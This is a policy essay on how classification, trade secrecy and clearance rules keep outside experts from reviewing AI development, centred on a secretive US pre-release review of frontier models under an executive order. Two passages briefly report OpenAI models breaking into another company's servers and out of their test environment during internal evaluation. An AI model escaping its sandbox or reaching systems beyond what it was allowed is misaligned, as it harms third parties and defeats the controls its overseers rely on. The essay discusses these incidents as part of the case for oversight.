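# Giving outside experts a voice in secret or classified AI development

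## How secrecy shuts out outside experts, and what a real voice would need

Outside experts, such as university researchers, civil society groups and independent specialists, examine the work of organisations they do not belong to. In most of science and much of public policy, they can read published work, repeat experiments and send officials critical comments without anyone's permission. They can do none of this for much of the work on artificial intelligence, because defence and intelligence agencies build and use AI systems under classification, and the companies that train frontier models (those among the most capable at the time) keep much of what they know about them as trade secrets.

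Agencies have given panels of outside scientists access to secret programmes, and AI companies have begun to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff. Officials also invite written comments from people who see none of the secret material. All of these can be called independent review, although the reviewers may have very different powers. How much they can do depends first on the kind of secrecy they face.

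### Classified information and trade secrets

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law because disclosing it could damage national security. In the United States, officials classify information under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An authorised official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do, and the severity of that damage determines whether the information is classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Officials may not classify something to hide a crime or a mistake, or to save an agency from embarrassment, though agencies largely police this rule themselves. People who leak classified information can go to prison.

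Classification is supposed to be temporary, so the official who classifies information sets a date or event for its declassification. Records of lasting historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years unless an agency secures an exemption, and anyone may request an earlier review. These rules help little with AI, because a model can be out of date within a year or two of its release.

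A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a company keeps confidential and the law protects from improper disclosure. The company doesn't need an official's approval for this protection, but it must take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, mostly through access controls and confidentiality contracts. Its usual remedy is a lawsuit under state law or the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, although deliberate theft is also a crime. Outsiders may still work out the same information independently or by taking apart a product they bought lawfully. The 2016 Act also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. Protection lasts until the information gets out or the company gives it up.

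A company can decide which outsiders to give access to, when, and on what terms, and outsiders normally cannot force it to let them in. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records subject to listed exemptions, does not cover a company's own files. It does cover documents that a company has given to an agency, but the exemptions include trade secrets and classified material.

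Both kinds of secrecy can also apply to the same model. The government can ordinarily classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a company's model usually remains a trade secret even when the government's findings about it are classified. Under Executive Order 14409, for instance, a "covered frontier model" is one whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.

### What a clearance gives and what it costs

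To see classified information, an outsider needs a security clearance, which is a government's decision that a person may be trusted with such information up to a given level. People cannot apply for a clearance on their own; an agency, or a contractor working for one, must sponsor them. The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, money, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators check the answers and may interview people who know the candidate, and trained officials weigh the results against published guidelines.

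Security clearance requirements exclude many of the people best able to judge AI. In a report on bringing experts into government during a crisis, the Institute for Law & AI found that most of the relevant expertise is in companies, universities and non-profit groups. Only US citizens can obtain the clearances that such work often requires, which excludes a significant portion of the AI experts working in the country. Rules on past drug use discourage or disqualify others. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to specially controlled intelligence can take from six months to over a year. Conflict-of-interest rules are also an obstacle because many specialists hold stock or options in AI companies. The institute was writing about emergencies, in which days matter, but a year's wait would also defeat a review meant to finish before an agency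 starts using a model.

A security clearance does not by itself give someone access to secret files. Under the need-to-know rule, cleared people see only the secrets their task requires, and the officials who hold the files decide which those are. A mathematician cleared to examine one code system, for example, has no right to see a related one. This is awkward for reviewers, who must often know that a document exists before they can argue for seeing it. The rule also lets an agency quietly narrow an inquiry by defining the task tightly, without revoking anyone's clearance.

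Outside experts who accept a clearance remain bound by secrecy rules after their access ends. Before seeing anything, a newly cleared person signs a nondisclosure agreement that binds for life unless the government grants a written release. Many must also submit certain writings to the government before publishing them, a duty called prepublication review. Its scope varies by agency and is broadest for people who have handled intelligence. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not contend in court that the book contained classified information, but the Supreme Court in 1980 still ordered Snepp to surrender the profits because skipping the review was itself a breach. An academic who spends one summer on a cleared panel (a group of outsiders given clearances to review an agency's secret work) may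 therefore have to show officials drafts on related subjects decades later. Some scholars decline clearances for this reason, accepting less access so that they can speak freely about what they do see.

### Why courts rarely review the loss of a clearance

The government can also revoke a clearance, and the law gives the person who loses it few ways to object. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a submarine refit base in Bremerton, Washington, after the Navy denied him a required clearance because of his criminal record. The narrow question was whether the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, could examine the substance of that denial when it reviewed his dismissal.

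The justices held that it could not. They reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that an agency should grant one only when doing so is clearly consistent with national security. Deciding whether to grant a clearance means predicting how a person might behave under pressure, and the justices thought it "not reasonably possible for an outside nonexpert body" to second-guess that prediction. The board could still check whether the agency had followed the required procedures.

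Louis Fisher pointed out in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009), a study for the Law Library of Congress, that *Egan* began as a dispute about what Congress had intended in a statute. Executive officials still often cite the case to support broad and even unchecked presidential power over secrets. Lower courts have mostly followed *Egan*'s cautious approach. In April 2026, a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal of a suit by a former Homeland Security employee who alleged that his clearance had stalled in retaliation for earlier discrimination claims (Bloomberg Law, *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied*, 2026).

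The case of Mark Zaid shows most clearly what this means for a critic. Zaid is a Washington lawyer who represents whistleblowers, and he had held a clearance for over two decades. The facts come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025). In 2019 Zaid advised the intelligence official whose complaint led to President Trump's first impeachment. In February 2025 he sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the attack on the Capitol. The following month the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced on social media that she had revoked his clearance, and Trump issued a memorandum ordering every agency to cut off access for Zaid and other named people. Zaid then lost access even to classified documents he had filed himself for current clients. The government acknowledged that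 it had given him none of the usual process.

Judge Amir Ali blocked the revocation in December 2025. Under *Egan*, he could not decide whether Zaid could be trusted with secrets. He relied on a rule that the federal appeals court in Washington has applied since 1993, which lets judges review whether an agency's method of assessing a person was constitutional, but not the assessment itself. The government had not assessed Zaid at all. Ali found it likely that the government had retaliated against Zaid for his legal work and had denied him due process.

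That protection is limited. Zaid went nine months without his clearance before the ruling. On the same reasoning, the decision would be much harder to challenge if an agency had reached it through an ordinary individual review. Zaid could also cite his clients' right to a lawyer of their choice, which a computer scientist on an advisory panel could not do. The government appealed, and the appeals court heard argument on May 14, 2026. In June, the Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University that supported Zaid, still listed the case as awaiting decision. In a related appeal heard the same day, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*, a government lawyer argued that courts could not review a president's revocation of a clearance even if the reason were the holder's race or refusal to pay a bribe.

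An expert's standing inside an agency may not help either. In August 2025 Gabbard revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, including Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the National Security Agency (NSA) and a recognised AI specialist. The agency's acting director pleaded for him without success, according to WMAL's *NSA Boss Tried to Save Scientist From Clearance Purge* (2025), which drew on New York Times reporting. Gabbard accused the group of politicising and leaking intelligence. Her memorandum, as quoted in a letter from the House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025), also listed failure to meet "professional analytic tradecraft standards" among the grounds, but did not specify which grounds applied to whom. Nguyen was an insider and not a public critic, but outside advisers hold their clearances under the same power. An adviser whose job is to find fault with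 official analysis has reason to be wary when the quality of analysis can be a ground for removal.

Congress could in principle pass a law giving dismissed reviewers a hearing before someone other than the agency they reviewed, because the appeals court, in the passages that Judge Ali quoted, described clearance decisions as beyond review "at least absent congressional action".

### The double black box

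Even an outsider with a security clearance and full access would have trouble understanding an AI system. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this problem a "double black box" in an essay for Just Security, a website on law and security policy. The first box is national security secrecy. The public cannot see what is classified, Congress has few staff and limited expertise to oversee it, and courts largely defer to the executive. The second box is the AI system, whose internal workings neither its users nor its programmers can generally follow. When an agency uses AI in secret, overseers cannot see what officials are doing, and the officials cannot fully explain it.

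The Defense Department uses computer vision to pick out threatening activity, and eventually possible targets, in thousands of hours of drone footage. An overseer would want to know whether a given strike was lawful, which now depends partly on how the software reached its recommendation. If the strike was a mistake, the officer, whoever approved the software, or its developer might be to blame. Deeks argues that these questions were already hard to answer under classification and that AI makes each of them harder.

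Because the public cannot check classified AI, Deeks looks to substitutes that can, which she calls surrogates. The traditional ones are congressional committees, courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. She would strengthen them, for example with a law on high-risk national security AI modelled on the existing covert action statute, or a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff. She also suggests less obvious surrogates, namely foreign allies, states and cities, and US technology companies. These have expertise or infrastructure that the government needs, and are often obliged to keep its secrets, so they can press for changes from the inside.

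The argument is persuasive about the problem but less so about the newer surrogates. A company that sells a system to the Pentagon has leverage but also a contract to protect, and an ally may care more about getting intelligence than about restraint. Both also have secrets of their own. The essay does not name independent academics or civil society groups as surrogates, although Deeks says her list is incomplete. They have less leverage than any of the surrogates she names, but they offer technical skill without a direct stake in the programme, which may matter more for opening the second box.

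### The case for secrecy and the case for review

The case for secrecy is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. An adversary who learns what a surveillance system can detect will learn to avoid it. Details of an unrepaired software flaw, or of a way to make a model help with a weapon, are dangerous whoever holds them, however good their intentions. If competitors can copy a training method for free, its inventor has less reason to fund the next one. Facts that seem harmless individually can also add up to something useful. An agency can release information later if it has kept too much secret, but it cannot undo a disclosure.

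Secrecy removes the usual means of catching errors. Deeks notes that it can lead to sloppiness and groupthink, and that officials have the same cognitive biases as everyone else but no outsiders to correct them. The people who judge a secret programme are usually those who built it, funded it or staked their careers on it, so even honest ones may judge it too leniently. Secrecy also limits democratic control, because voters cannot accept or reject a policy they do not know exists. Delaying disclosure is not always safe either, since releasing records after 25 years does not help people whom a faulty system has harmed in the meantime.

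The arguments for secrecy and for outside review conflict less often than it seems. Most arguments for secrecy are about keeping information from adversaries and rivals, while many arguments for review are about who gets to examine the system. Structured access can address both by letting a small group of outsiders examine a system under set limits on what they may see, do, take away and publish. Each additional reviewer could still leak information, and outsiders make mistakes too. Structured access also does nothing for public consent unless the reviewers can tell the public something. The main disagreement is therefore over the limits, which the body under review usually sets.

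### Five questions

How much of a voice outsiders have under such an arrangement depends on what they see, who picks them, who can remove them, what they may publish, who must answer them, and what changes as a result.

What outside experts can check depends mainly on whether they see the material itself or someone else's account of it. Experts who receive only a briefing can check whether it is coherent, but not whether it is true. It helps a great deal if they can run their own tests and ask for documents that nobody offered. Who selects the experts also matters, because an organisation that chooses its own reviewers can avoid difficult ones without refusing anybody. A government can remove an expert by revoking a clearance or, less visibly, by letting an appointment lapse, and a company can decline to renew a contract.

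Outside experts' findings may be kept secret, reduced to a one-line verdict, or published as a full report. Between total silence and full publication, the inspected body often has a redaction right, which lets it remove passages from an outsider's report before publication. The harm depends on the terms of that right. A damning report can still be published if the body may remove only technical details that would help an attacker, but this may not be possible if it can remove anything "sensitive". Reviewers should at least be free to say that they disagree with the official conclusion and that something is missing from the published version.

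For outside experts to have a real voice, someone with the power to act on their advice must have a duty to reply and give reasons. Without that duty, officials can acknowledge the advice and carry on as before. The duty can also be owed to a third party, such as a legislature or a court, which can then ask why officials didn't act on the advice.

The last question is the hardest to settle from outside. An agency that drops a programme after a critical review may have already planned to drop it, and one that adopts a recommendation may never credit it. Advice that officials rejected may also have been wrong, so a lack of change does not prove that nobody listened. The best evidence is a dated record of what the organisation intended before the outsiders reported and what it did afterwards, but secret programmes often keep that record secret.

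## The US government's classified review of frontier AI models

The US government now examines some frontier models before companies release them. President Trump created this review on June 2, 2026, by signing Executive Order 14409. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), but the administration has withheld from the public the rules that agencies wrote to carry it out.

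### What section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3 gave the work to the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency). They had 60 days and had to consult others, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary.

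Their first task was to build a classified benchmarking process to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the classified threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The tests measure only cyber abilities, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model.

The order then leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult other officials but need not follow their advice. The phrase could refer to the threshold, the decision on each model, or both. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads it as both, which would mean the same official sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

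The second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because these partners get the model first. Their early access is meant to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose the partners together, but the order gives no criteria for choosing them.

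Section 3 ends with a provision that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. According to an essay in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have imposed a licence by this order anyway, because that would require either a new law from Congress or an existing statute, and the order invokes no such statute. Under a later clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so an outside expert whom officials ignore cannot sue under it.

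Events that month made it harder to believe that the review was voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the review's secrecy. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The department allowed a set of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. OpenAI also limited access to its new GPT-5.6 model on June 26, after talks with the administration.

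The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. That claim goes further than the order's text, which sets no penalty for not taking part. But a company deciding whether to take part now knows that the government has switched off a rival's product at very short notice.

### Where outside researchers appear in the order

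Section 3 mentions researchers once, where it directs officials to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It gives researchers no part in designing the tests, setting the threshold, examining a model or choosing trusted partners, and it does not mention civil society groups. The order also creates no advisory committee, which federal law would generally have required to be balanced and open.

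A university laboratory could in theory become a trusted partner, because the order does not define the term. Early access would let its staff study a model, but they would not see how the government had judged it.

### The government's testers stop publishing

Until June 2026, outsiders could read some of the government's findings about frontier models because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department, tested models and published assessments. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described this as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews powerful models and how much the public sees.

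Both parties raised objections. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser on June 26 about the reported halt. A press release from his office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), argued that publishing the findings would help the United States keep its competitive edge.

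CAISI had still not resumed by November. The unit had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration had also asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026). The November reporting supports the claim that the halt occurred, but the reason given for it still rests on anonymous accounts.

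Without CAISI's reports, outsiders cannot check the government's findings or even learn which models officials have tested. But publication was always voluntary, and officials could stop it at any time. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the results. The executive order does not mention CAISI.

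### Who saw the framework

On August 3 the administration announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It did not release the text, name the companies taking part or cite a legal basis. An unnamed White House official acknowledged that the framework was not classified but told reporters that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's complaint, which quotes an Axios report.

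Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft of the framework and sent in edits in late July, according to Politico reporting cited by Fortune (2026). On August 4, representatives of Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended a closed meeting in Washington about the text. A second Fortune article (2026) described the text they discussed as the "current draft", although the White House had called the framework finished the day before the meeting. The companies under review could therefore comment on the rules, perhaps even after the official deadline.

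Five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to six senior officials on August 3 about the government's restrictions on AI models. The senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, supported security reviews but wanted published standards. Their fourth question was whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and if so in what capacity and under what legal authority. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

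A letter from five senators in the minority cannot compel a reply, and further pressure did not get the framework released. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish it. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They also warned that rules known only to the largest AI companies could entrench those companies at the expense of smaller and open-source developers.

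In October, two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the framework's text (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Later that month, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that remained unknown, such as which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could exclude government testers in allied countries, who are among the few outsiders with the skills and facilities to check the NSA's work.

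### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works on threats to democratic institutions, sent FOIA requests for the rules to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought the framework's full text, the names of companies that had joined, been invited or been considered, and the legal authority behind it. It also sought the terms of participation, and the same information about companies and legal authority, for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched in July under another part of the order.

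FOIA normally gives an agency 20 working days to respond, but a requester can ask for faster treatment by showing an urgent need to inform the public. Protect Democracy sued in federal court in Washington on September 1 to enforce its request for faster treatment. It argued that new models appear every few weeks or months, so information about how officials review them could be out of date before an ordinary case ended. It also argued that the secrecy hindered safety research. OpenAI models had broken into another company's servers during internal testing in July, and independent evaluators studying that failure could not know whether the government tested for it.

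The group said it wanted only the unclassified procedures and terms around the benchmarks and thresholds, which were themselves classified. This made the request harder to refuse on security grounds, but granting it would not have let anyone check the tests themselves.

The case moved quickly at first. By September 15 the government had handed over 132 pages, which Protect Democracy shared with the AI critic Gary Marcus. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the release revealed the framework only "very partly". In a September 15 report to the court, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that officials had given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. It no longer asked for the list of participating companies.

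On October 30 the government refused to release any of the records it had found in those categories. It did so despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Protect Democracy posted the letter and the accompanying Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. The two documents, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises, cover 30 records totalling 60 pages:

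| Records | Pages | Description | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| 1 | 7 | Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 5 |
| 28 | 46 | Emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government said it could not separate and release any part of these records. The index lists nothing described as terms for GOLD EAGLE. The only document it lists for the legal authority behind both programmes is the May draft, which predates the signed order.

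Officials were approving trusted partners by June 25, five weeks before they finished the framework. They said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office. If officials usually choose partners from AI companies' customer lists, a research institute or civil society group that is not already a customer has little chance of selection.

### How the exemptions apply

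A judge can review an agency's refusal to release records under FOIA. The government relied on four of the law's nine exemptions, and its case is stronger for some records than for others.

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. According to the October letter, disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the White House official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, which the rules allow even after a FOIA request, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. Or they may consider only certain passages classified, in which case they would normally have to release the rest. If the text was already classified when the companies' employees read it, each of those employees should have had a clearance.

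Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps confidential. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields details of cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. Rules that officials wrote for companies do not obviously fit that description.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone outside government. It is probably the government's best argument for withholding the emails. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, officials have not had to prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, and companies generally keep their customer lists private. Attackers might also use a list of trusted partners to identify which hospitals, banks or utilities to target for access to a powerful model.

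Exemption 5 protects internal government documents that a court would treat as privileged. The government invoked the privileges for presidential communications, deliberations before a decision, and legal advice. These fit the May draft well because it was unfinished and discussed legal authorities. They fit the July framework less well if it was the final version, because the deliberative privilege generally covers advice leading up to a policy, not the policy itself, though the privilege for presidential communications can protect final documents too. In a 2001 dispute over water rights, the Supreme Court held that papers from outside parties pursuing their own interests do not count as internal. Protect Democracy could use that reasoning to challenge the withholding of a text that AI companies had helped to edit.

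Judges usually defer to agencies on national security, but they expect an explanation. The Justice Department (2025) summarised a ruling from September 2025 in which a federal judge in Washington found an intelligence office's index of withheld documents too generic to assess. The judge said deference "is not equivalent to acquiescence". A plaintiff who wins on that point often gets a more detailed index first, and may get the documents later or not at all.

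Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the October exemptions when it published its summary on November 6, and none had been reported by early December. A full answer in twelve weeks was fast by FOIA's standards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete even simple requests. FOIA did force the government to list its records and give reasons, which neither the senators nor the coalition could do. But it has not given outside experts the framework, and even full release would give them no say in its contents.

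### Proposed remedies

The government has good reasons to keep parts of the review secret. If it published its test questions, developers could train models to pass them, and foreign intelligence services could learn which cyber abilities worry the NSA. These reasons support hiding the tests, and perhaps the exact threshold, but they apply much less to the time limits, the criteria for trusted partners or the means of appeal.

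Liu proposes sending specialists who already hold clearances to examine the tests. The Defense Department would designate federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. Universities or non-profits run these centres for a government sponsor under long-term contracts. Liu's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for federal use. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the contracts and facilities already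 exist.

Using these centres would solve the clearance problem better than starting with uncleared academics. It would also provide a technical check on the NSA director's judgement, which now has none. But the centres depend on the government instead of the companies. The Institute for Defense Analyses centre on Liu's list does much of its work for the NSA, whose benchmark it would be assessing. The Defense Department would choose the assessors and could later drop them. Since the assessors could hardly publish classified findings, they would be more useful as critics if they had a right to report disagreements to Congress.

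Liu also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. This seems the easiest fix. It need not reveal any names or test questions, and it would let rejected applicants see which requirements they had failed.

Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, would instead make the threshold public and keep the tests secret. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published limits on encryption strength or computer hardware performance so that companies knew when the rules applied to them, while its assessment methods stayed classified. For AI, officials could publish the kinds of cyber ability that trigger a review, along with a rough screen such as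 the amount of computing power used in training.

Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A developer can stay just under the limit, use better methods to get more ability from the same computing power, or add dangerous skills in later training that uses little of it. De Mooy therefore treats computing power as a first filter, to be followed by tests of what the model can do. Cyber ability is harder to express as a number than the length of an encryption key, so a public threshold for AI would leave officials more room for interpretation than the export rules did.

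De Mooy would also set a maximum length for reviews, after which the developer could release the model unless the government named a legal power to stop it and explained why. Developers could appeal to a different authority. Officials would publish yearly figures on how many models they had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided, and would have to notify Congress or an inspector general if they failed to report. From these figures, outside experts could notice, for example, that the government had never restricted a model, or that one company's reviews took twice as long as another's. They still could not tell whether the secret tests measured the right things, which Liu's assessors would check.

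Neither proposal helps with a model its developer never submits. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if officials drew the criteria too narrowly. Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary system with mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm. A statute would also give the review the firm legal basis that the executive order lacks.

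Mandatory review might not reach every dangerous model. The order's 30-day period runs up to a planned release, so a model that a company uses only internally might never trigger it. The models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July did their damage during an internal evaluation. A law meant to close this gap would have to cover some models well before release. It would also have to specify how it applies to models that anyone can download. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy's case page (Allen, 2026), describes the current framework as covering certain models whose code is not released. Unless Congress added a role for outsiders, mandatory review would give the NSA more power without giving anyone else a way to check its judgement.

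### What happened when a supplier objected

AI companies that work for the military know more about its secret systems than most outside experts ever will, which is partly why Deeks thought they could press for changes from the inside. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon, which was running the company's Claude models on classified systems. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

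Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline at the end of February 2026. When the company did not give way, Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under a law that the government had reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei and never used against an American company, according to Terms.Law's *Trump AI Policy Analysis 2026* (2026). Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude and gave the Defense Department six months to move its classified systems to other models.

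The government defended two parallel designations under different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

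The California ruling was based on why the government had acted, while the appeals ruling was based on what Anthropic could do to a system the military relied on. The appeals court's concern has some merit, because a supplier that can change a model might weaken it at a bad moment. But most companies that train and update their own models can do this to some degree. If that ability is enough to justify a designation, a supplier's protection depends heavily on proving that officials meant to punish it, much as Zaid's case over his clearance did.

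Anthropic was not a neutral reviewer, because it had a commercial interest and wanted to limit what an elected government could do with a product the government had bought. Many people would say Congress should decide those limits. Despite the designation, the company still commented on the draft framework in July and attended the August meeting. It could also afford to fight in two courts at once, and it had plenty of customers outside the government. A small testing firm that depended on Pentagon contracts would probably have had to drop its objection or close.

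## Written comments to official AI bodies that handle secrets

Most academics and civil society groups have neither a security clearance nor a product that the government needs. They can still write to official bodies, and US law protects their right to do so in two main settings, when an outside committee advises the executive branch and when an agency makes a binding rule. Writing a comment takes little effort and does not bind its author to secrecy. The procedure that applies determines whether anyone has to answer it.

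### What the law gives a commenter

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 covers most groups that advise the president or an agency, unless all their members are full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. A committee must announce its meetings in the Federal Register, hold them in public and make its papers available, except those an agency could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Anyone with an interest in the subject may file a written statement.

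An agency can close a meeting to protect classified information, but it must still accept written statements. In May 2026 the Pentagon's Science, Technology and Innovation Board met for three days in Huntsville, Alabama, to consider the status of a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) said that the classified and unclassified material were too intertwined to discuss separately, so the whole meeting was closed to the public. Statements had to arrive at least three days beforehand, or the members might not see them until a later meeting. All statements would become public documents, so experts could not safely include anything sensitive. But the notice announced the board's question a month ahead, and a specialist in missile testing could have written something relevant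 from that alone.

FACA does not require a committee to answer a statement or to show that anyone read it. The committee only gives advice, so a commenter has to persuade its members and then hope that they persuade the agency. The Act's one duty to respond applies to committee recommendations, not to outside comments. When a committee that advises the president submits a public report, the president has a year to tell Congress what the government will do about the recommendations, or why it will do nothing.

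Commenters have a stronger position in ordinary rulemaking. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency making a binding rule generally publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains its final decision. Courts require the agency to respond to significant comments, roughly those raising a point that, if true, would call for changing the rule. A judge can strike down a rule because the agency ignored such a comment.

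However, the 1946 Act exempts internal procedures, general statements of policy, and rules to the extent that they involve a military or foreign affairs function. A separate statute exempts most export-control decisions from the public-comment requirement, so the Commerce Department did not have to seek comments before it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026. Much of the government's secret AI work therefore lacks the one procedure that obliges officials to answer outsiders.

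FACA does not cover committees that the CIA sets up or uses, or those of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence if the director decides that a committee cannot comply for reasons of national security. Congress can also exempt other bodies by name, as it did for the advisory board of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites. The general exemption does not list the NSA, so an outside committee advising it on frontier models would normally have to follow FACA.

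### The lawsuit against the National Security Commission on AI

Even a body that FACA covers may not follow it. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for defence and security. Its 15 members, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, received more than 100 briefings from government agencies and members of Congress. They held several closed meetings and published no notices, agendas or minutes for them, according to the account in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020).

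The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit research group, wrote to the commission in September 2019. It asked for the commission's records, advance notice of its meetings, and access to those meetings. The commission acknowledged the letter but did nothing more, and EPIC sued two weeks later under FOIA and FACA.

The government first argued that the commission was not an "agency" and so did not have to release records under FOIA. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this argument on December 3, 2019, because the commission was an agency under the plain words of the law. EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019) quotes the judge comparing the government to "a stranger offering candy to a child" for inviting the court not to read the statute literally.

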